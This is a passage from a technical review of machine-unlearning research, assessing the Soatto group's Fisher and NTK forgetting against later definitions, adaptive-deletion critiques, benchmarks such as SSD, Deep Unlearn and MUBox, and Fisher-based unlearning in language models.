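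Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, shows how small a bound would have to be to give real protection. It limits how far apart two distributions can be, measured as the largest difference in the probability they give to any event:

difference ≤ √(KL / 2).

An attacker who guesses between two equally likely training histories is right half the time by chance, and can improve on that by at most half of this difference. To keep the success rate below 55%, the divergence must be at most 0.02 nats. Above 2 nats the inequality adds no limit, because the difference can never exceed 1.

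Still, a loose upper bound doesn't show that a leak exists. The 2019 bound compares models seed by seed. If deleting the photographs moved every individual model a long way but left the models as a group spread over the same region, the bound would be large even though an attacker who doesn't know the seed could learn nothing. The bound also covers every possible readout function, however impractical.

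The method did much better where the true divergence was small enough to estimate directly. Golatkar and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier 100 times with a cluster of data points and 100 times without it, then compared the resulting distributions. After scrubbing, less than 1 nat of information about the cluster remained. So the definition can work when researchers can compute the divergence, but for deep networks the group could compute only a bound far too large to rule out even a perfect membership test.

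### Checking without a retrained model

Calculating even that loose bound requires the retraining that scrubbing is supposed to avoid, because the formula includes w′, the retrained weights. Averaging over seeds means retraining several times. According to the 2019 abstract, the bound "can be estimated efficiently even for deep neural networks", but this is true only if retraining is considered efficient. Calculating the 2020 bound on outputs also requires a retrained model.

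In the method's defence, w′ is needed only to check the scrubbing. Researchers can test the method by retraining on a small benchmark, and developers can then use it elsewhere without retraining. But a bound calculated for one network and forget set may not hold for another, so developers have experimental evidence that the method tends to work but no guarantee for a particular deletion. Guo's method does provide that guarantee, though for a narrower range of models.

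Xu and Strohmer object to any definition that depends on a retrained model, which they call an anchor, and they mention "parameter scrubbing" among the approaches affected. An outside auditor can't inspect a retrained model if the company never made one, and if the company did make one, the auditor has to verify that it is what the company claims. Proposed solutions rely on training logs, random seeds or other records that are easy to fake or may be unavailable.

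Their alternative, marginal unlearning, uses only the released model and the original data. Imagine that an auditor flips a coin. On heads the auditor draws an example from the retain set, and on tails from the retain and forget sets mixed in their original proportions. The auditor feeds the example to the model and shows an observer only the output. If the observer can't tell how the coin landed, the forget set adds nothing distinctive to the model's outputs. With Ŷ for the output and Z for the coin, the practical version of the test requires

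I(Ŷ; Z) ≤ μ,

where I is mutual information and μ a small tolerance, and it also requires the model to perform well on the retain set. Xu and Strohmer prove that a model meeting both conditions gives outputs close to those of a good retrained model. However, their limit on the distance includes a term for how differently the retrained model treats the two pools of data, which an auditor can't measure without retraining.

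Small forget sets pose a further difficulty. If the forget set is 100 images out of 50,000, it makes up only 0.2% of the mixed pool. Since the auditor uses that pool only half the time, just one draw in a thousand comes from the forget set. The outputs of a network that had forgotten nothing would carry at most about 0.0007 nats of information about the coin, so the network would pass unless the auditor set μ lower than that. Xu and Strohmer's strictest version, which limits the odds for every possible output, would be harder for such a network to pass. But both versions cover only outputs, so they can miss information that remains in the weights, which Soatto's group set out to remove.

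### Weights or behaviour

Soatto's group raised a fourth objection to its own work. In 2020 Golatkar and colleagues wrote that a bound on weights "may be overly restrictive" because many settings of a network's weights produce the same outputs, and they argued for studying the final outputs instead. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network does. But the differences between equivalent settings could still leak information about the forget set to someone who downloads the weights.

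Judging forgetting by a model's outputs also has problems. An attacker can design an input on which the output hardly changes when the weights change. The noise added during scrubbing then barely affects that output, so the attacker may be able to detect even a slight difference from the retrained model. Golatkar and colleagues also left open whether an attacker with unlimited queries could work out all the weights, in which case hiding them would give no protection.

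Golatkar and colleagues had conceded a related point in 2019. Mutual information measures everything an attacker could learn with unlimited computing power. They give the example of an attacker who knows the training procedure and simulates every possible training run to see which ones fit the weights. No real attacker could do this for a deep network, so the definition may require removing information that nobody can extract. They suggest studying a realistic set of readout functions instead. A definition limited to those functions would be easier to satisfy, but it would no longer protect against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

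### When people react to the model

The last objection is that people may request deletion because of something the model revealed. For instance, if researchers showed that a model exposes members of a certain group, many of those members might want their data removed. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, call such requests adaptive and show that they can break guarantees that hold when people choose without seeing the model.

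Their main example is SISA, which assigns training examples to shards at random. Its guarantee assumes that deletion requests are independent of that assignment. If people choose what to delete after seeing the models, the examples left in each shard are no longer a random selection, whereas retraining from scratch would assign them at random again. Gupta and colleagues used this difference to build attacks that distinguished SISA from true retraining on three image datasets. They propose adding noise to what the system publishes so that it reveals little about the system's random choices.

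They found that methods are safe if they use no randomness or draw it only after the request arrives. They include an approach by Golatkar and colleagues that trains a network on permanent data and then fits a convex model to user data. This description matches Mixed-Linear Forgetting. Fisher forgetting is less clear. It draws its noise after the request, but it starts from weights that depend on the random seed used in training, and its bound averages over seeds. The bound therefore doesn't cover the case where someone who has seen the weights chooses a forget set that is unusually hard to remove from that particular model.

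Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, go further and argue that even perfect retraining can reveal deleted data. In their example, a dataset contains either −2, −1 and 2, or −2, 1 and 2, and the model outputs the sum of the numbers. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks to be deleted. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. The first dataset sums to −1, so retraining after removing −2 and −1 gives an output of 2. The second sums to 1, so retraining after removing 1 and 2 gives −2. An observer who knows how people react, but sees only the final output, can tell whether the deleted data included −1 or 1.

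This example does count against the Soatto group's definition. The scrubbed model is identical to the retrained one, so the divergence is zero, but the output still identifies a deleted number. The definition assumes that the retain set reveals nothing improper about the forget set, but here it reveals the deleted number. The group's proof that divergence limits what an attacker learns fails when the choice of what to delete depends on the deleted data.

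Chourasia and Shah also object that definitions based on retraining reject some valid deletions. A developer who replaces the model with a fixed, untrained one has removed the data, but the result looks nothing like a retrained model. The Soatto group's definition avoids this problem because its reference function can return that fixed model instead of a retrained one.

Chourasia and Shah prove that a system with hidden stored data can satisfy an unlearning guarantee at every release and still reveal a deleted record over many releases. The 2019 paper recommends storing the curvature of the original loss, computed on all the data, in case the retain set is no longer available when a deletion request arrives. A developer who kept using that curvature after a deletion would be keeping something derived from the deleted examples.

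Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, report that definitions that ignore adaptive requests remain popular, and that researchers often test methods on randomly chosen forget sets. To account for adaptive requests, Chourasia and Shah would compare the unlearned model with something that never depended on the deleted record, even through other people's requests. They prove that meeting this standard also requires protecting the privacy of the people who stay in the dataset. They provide that protection through differential privacy, the requirement that Soatto's group had set out to relax.

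## Do the methods work, and do they scale?

Developers need to know whether scrubbing can remove data from a deep network without ruining it. The Soatto group tested its own methods on small datasets, where NTK forgetting did well and Fisher forgetting did less well. Since 2022, at least four outside teams have tested Fisher forgetting on deep networks, and two of them also tested NTK forgetting. In all of these tests, Fisher forgetting either left the data in place or badly damaged the network.

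### An adversarial test

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, credit the 2019 paper with first defining the requirement that scrubbed models match retrained ones, which they call "model indistinguishability". They then tested the group's methods on forgetting a whole class, using the group's training procedure and a five-class subset of CIFAR-10 that the group had used.

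| Model | Deleted class still recognised (training images) | Deleted class still recognised (new images) | Test error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3% | 97.6% | 26.7% | – |
| Fisher forgetting | 94.6% | 98.0% | 33.2% | 142 s |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 0.0% | 41.4% | 9.8 s |

After Fisher forgetting, the network recognised the deleted class as well as before, and scrubbing took 14 times as long as retraining. NTK forgetting was just as slow. Its test error was 31.0%, lower than the retrained model's, because the retrained model gets every test image of the deleted class wrong. Goel and colleagues therefore read a lower test error as a sign of incomplete forgetting.

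Deleting a class is also an easy test. When Goel's team retrained only the last layer of a 110-layer network, the network scored like a fully retrained one, although its earlier layers had not changed. The team therefore designed a harder test called interclass confusion. The tester picks two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and swaps the labels on some of their training images. A network trained on this data learns to confuse the two animals. The tester then uses the unlearning method to delete the mislabelled images, and counts how many cats and dogs the network still mixes up. A model retrained without those images has not learned from the wrong labels, so any confusion beyond that model's level comes from the deleted data. Errors on the mislabelled images show memorisation, while errors on new images show that the network generalised from the bad labels.

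This test did detect what remained after retraining the last layer. Soatto's group had used whole-class deletion in its own experiments, so good scores there are weak evidence of forgetting. Fisher forgetting failed the easier test, and Goel's team could not run the harder one on it because the group's methods needed too much memory on the full CIFAR-10 dataset.

It would probably have failed that too. If half of the cat and dog labels are wrong, the original network can do little better than guess between the two animals, whereas a network retrained on the correct labels does much better. The unlearned network has to improve to match the retrained one, and adding noise gives it no new information about cats and dogs.

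Goel and colleagues also prove that two networks can have almost identical weights and test error but differ greatly in fairness and in how well they resist malicious changes to their inputs. This is a strong argument against judging forgetting by error rates or by the distance between weights. It doesn't refute the Soatto group's definition, which covers every test, including those for fairness and robustness. But researchers can't apply that definition directly to a deep network, so in practice they use the weaker measures.

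### Shrinking weights instead of adding noise

Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, kept the Fisher matrix but dropped the noise. Their method, SSD, computes the diagonal of the matrix once on the full training set and once on the forget set. Call the two values for a given weight F_D and F_f. SSD changes the weight only if F_f is more than α times F_D, in which case

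w ← min(λ · F_D / F_f, 1) · w.

Most of SSD's image tests used an α of 10 and a λ of 1. With these settings, a weight that matters 20 times as much to the forget set as to the full dataset shrinks to a twentieth of its size, while one that matters five times as much does not change. To forget the "rocket" class of CIFAR-100, SSD changed only 1.7% of the network's weights. Fisher forgetting adds noise to every weight, and the amount does not depend on the forget set.

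Foster and colleagues say that, for the Soatto group's method, "the computational effort exceeds retraining". Their measurements on ResNet-18, a widely used image network, support this. CIFAR-20 in the table is CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups.

| Task | Measure | Retrained | Fisher | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20, forget one class | Retain-set accuracy | 82.1% | 5.8% | 83.0% |
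| | Time | 441 s | 5,871 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-100, forget one class | Retain-set accuracy | 72.8% | 1.2% | 74.5% |
| | Time | 1,805 s | 28,744 s | 120 s |
| CIFAR-10, forget 100 random images | Retain-set accuracy | 91.5% | 12.7% | 88.7% |
| | Time | 308 s | 3,225 s | 121 s |

Fisher forgetting's noise had erased nearly everything the networks had learned, leaving their accuracies close to chance. Guessing would give 5% with 20 classes, 1% with 100 and 10% with ten.

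SSD omits the other half of the Soatto group's proposal, the bound on remaining information. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that SSD has no mathematical guarantee and that repeated deletions will eventually degrade the network.

### Larger benchmarks

A badly chosen amount of noise in Fisher forgetting could explain such a collapse. Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, make that explanation less likely, because they tried 300 combinations of settings for each of 18 methods on every task. The tasks used nine pairings of five image datasets with two networks of about 11 million weights each, ResNet-18 and the transformer TinyViT. Each method had to forget a random 10% of the training data, starting from ten separately trained networks.

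Cadet and colleagues scored the methods in two ways. The first adds up the relative differences in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the retain, forget and test sets. The second measures how close a membership inference attack comes to random guessing. Fisher forgetting came last on both because it failed to produce a full set of usable models in any of the nine combinations. Influence unlearning, which estimates a shift in the weights much as Guo's Newton step does, failed in six. Cadet's team did not test NTK forgetting.

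Simpler methods did much better. One of them, convolution transpose, swaps the rows and columns of the weight grids in a network's convolutional layers and then trains on the retain set. It tied for first against the membership attack and was on average 10.6 times faster than retraining. Even fine-tuning, which had left the forget-set error at zero in the Soatto group's 2019 test, tied for first on accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, it lowered accuracy on the forget set from 98% to 55%, the same as the retrained model's. But these scores depend only on outputs, so they can't establish that the information has left the weights.

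The most recent of the four tests, *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), compared 23 methods, including both of the group's early methods but not Mixed-Linear Forgetting. It tested most of them on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For Fisher and NTK forgetting, it used the Soatto group's own experimental settings, which gave a less accurate starting network. The forget-set accuracies below are the retrained model's score plus the gaps reported in the paper.

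| Deleted data | Model | Test accuracy | Forget-set accuracy | Retrained model's forget-set accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of one class | Original | 81.2% | 100% | |
| | Fisher | 57.0% | 47.9% | 93.4% |
| | NTK | 80.8% | 100% | 93.4% |
| Images from all classes | Original | 81.2% | 100% | |
| | Fisher | 55.8% | 48.0% | 90.1% |
| | NTK | 81.4% | 100% | 90.1% |
| A whole class | Original | 83.8% | 100% | |
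| | Fisher | 58.2% | 51.0% | 0% |
| | NTK | 79.4% | 90.0% | 0% |

Fisher forgetting lowered the network's test accuracy by about 25 percentage points. NTK forgetting kept the network accurate but removed very little of the deleted data's influence. The comparison with retraining is rough, because the retrained scores appear to come from the stronger ResNet-18. This doesn't affect the target in the last rows, which would be zero for any network, because a retrained model can't recognise a class it has never seen. After NTK forgetting, the network still classified 90% of the deleted class correctly.

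That conflicts with the group's own 2020 results. Li and colleagues suspect that Fisher forgetting is very sensitive to its settings, and they observe that many methods do worse outside the experiments their inventors designed. SSD had the same problem. It forgot a whole class well, but test accuracy fell from 93.2% to 50.1% when it had to forget 1,000 images from all ten classes.

MUBox also shows how misleading output tests on a small dataset can be. Li's team ran five versions of a membership inference attack, each using a different feature of the network's output, and recorded the share of forgotten images that each version classified as unseen. After the Bad Teacher method was used to try to forget part of a class, the attack based on confidence classified 100% of the images as unseen, but the attack based on whether the network's answers were correct classified only 0.4% as unseen.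 The retrained model's figures were 13.7% and 6.6%. A researcher who ran only one of these attacks might report complete forgetting or none, depending on which they chose. The Soatto group's bound on every readout function was meant to avoid this problem.

### Time and memory

Fisher forgetting seems to be slow because its running time grows with the number of classes. Foster's timings work out to 323 seconds per class on CIFAR-10, 294 on CIFAR-20 and 287 on CIFAR-100, all of which have 50,000 training images. The Fisher matrix takes into account every label the network might give an image, so an exact calculation needs a separate gradient for each class, while ordinary training needs only one gradient per image in each pass. Many later methods, including SSD, save time by using only the correct label.

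Li's team reports the opposite, that Fisher forgetting took 1.6% as long as retraining. This is probably because they timed Fisher forgetting in the group's small set-up but retraining on all of CIFAR-10. Goel's and Foster's teams both compared the two on the same data, so their figures are better evidence.

For NTK forgetting, memory is the bigger problem. The method has to invert a matrix with one row and one column for every combination of a retained image and a class. With C classes and n retained images, the number of entries is

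(C · n)².

In the group's 2020 experiments, which used 475 retained images and five classes, the matrix had 5.6 million entries and took up about 23 megabytes at four bytes per entry. For all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and ten classes, it would take up about a terabyte. The computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width, so inverting the larger matrix would take about nine million times as much computation.

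The gradients also take up space. Each combination of image and class has a gradient with one number per weight, so storing the gradients for 500 images, five classes and a million weights would take 10 gigabytes. This may be why Li and colleagues measured 35.9 gigabytes of storage for NTK forgetting even in the small set-up. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that the method did not yet scale to production. Their next method, Mixed-Linear Forgetting, avoids building such a matrix.

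### Language models

Researchers have since applied related mathematics to language models thousands of times larger than the networks in the 2019 tests. The best evidence comes from McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. Their method, K-FADE, uses the update

w ← w + η G⁻¹∇L_f(w),

where L_f is the loss on the forget set, η the step size and G the Fisher matrix for the retain set. The gradient makes the model worse on the forget set, and G⁻¹ steers the change away from weights that affect the retain set. This is essentially the Newton step that Soatto's group dropped for deep networks in 2019 because the diagonal of the Fisher matrix was too crude.

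McKinney and colleagues use a better approximation of the Fisher matrix, called K-FAC, which keeps some of the interactions between weights. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full Fisher matrix has about 280 trillion entries and its diagonal has 17 million. K-FAC stores two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, with 34 million entries in total, about twice as many as the diagonal.

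McKinney's team tried both approximations on Phi-1.5, a small language model. The diagonal version could eventually match a retrained model's behaviour on the forgotten material, but it did much more damage to the rest of the model than the other did.

They then tested K-FADE on Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights, after training it on facts about invented authors. The goal was to make the model forget a tenth of them. The benchmark's main score is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model's outputs with a retrained model's. A score near 1 means the test detected no difference. K-FADE scored 0.85, and the best rival method scored 0.02. For general usefulness, K-FADE scored 0.57, against 0.61 for the retrained model.

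In a second test, K-FADE lowered the accuracy of another seven-billion-weight model, Zephyr, on questions related to biological weapons from 64.3% to 30.1%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell by only about one point. But after 200 steps of further training, the model had regained nearly all of the lost ability, even when the new text was harmless biology papers. Those papers are unlikely to have taught the model the dangerous material that quickly, so the short relearn time means that much of the information was probably still in the weights.

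McKinney and colleagues say that their method has no formal guarantee and can't protect a model whose weights are public. They also exclude the case that motivated Soatto's group, in which people withdraw their data and the developer must remove it even if that makes the model less useful.

Other researchers still use the diagonal. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) justifies this by citing evidence that off-diagonal entries are usually smaller than diagonal ones by a factor of about √n in a matrix with n rows. But each row has n − 1 off-diagonal entries, and their squares add up to about the square of the diagonal entry, so ignoring them all can matter, as McKinney's results suggest.

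*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) simplifies further by replacing the average of the squared gradients with the square of the average gradient. If two examples have gradients of 3 and −3 for some weight, the first formula gives 9 and the second gives 0, so the second can make a weight that matters to both examples look irrelevant.

*AIM* (2026), a method for models that handle both images and text, cites Golatkar's work as a precedent for measuring importance with the Fisher matrix. It stores the matrix for the full dataset once training ends. When a deletion request arrives, it computes the matrix for the forget set and subtracts it from the stored one to estimate the retain set's matrix without needing the retained data. The 2019 paper had also suggested storing the curvature for this situation.

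*Forgetting-MarI* (2025) draws more on the group's information theory than on its use of the Fisher matrix. The method trains a language model to reduce the mutual information that the forget set adds to the model's outputs beyond what the retain set already provides. The paper also proves that this quantity limits how accurately anyone can detect the forget set's influence on those outputs. The 2019 guarantee had a similar form but covered the weights as well.

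### The group changes course

Soatto's group has moved away from scrubbing ordinary networks. Its newer methods organise training to make deletion easy, which is consistent with the doubts Achille and colleagues raised in 2023.

Sharded training loses accuracy because separately trained models can't learn from combinations of examples in different shards. In *SAFE* (2023), Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, including Achille, Golatkar and Soatto, try to recover that accuracy by connecting the shards in a graph, so that each part of the system may also learn from the shards connected to its own. This makes the system more accurate, but a deletion requires retraining more parts. The retraining still removes all influence of the deleted data. To limit the computation required, SAFE trains small add-on modules called adapters on top of a shared pre-trained network.

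Liu, Golatkar and Soatto (2023) extended the linear approach to transformers in *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal*. They replaced a pre-trained transformer with its linear approximation and fine-tuned that, as Mixed-Linear Forgetting had done with the last layers of an image network. The result was about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning on several image-classification tasks, and took a similar order of computation. Because the model is linear in its new weights, the fine-tuning loss is convex, which proofs like Guo's require.

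Like Mixed-Linear Forgetting, both methods leave the pre-trained network underneath untouched.
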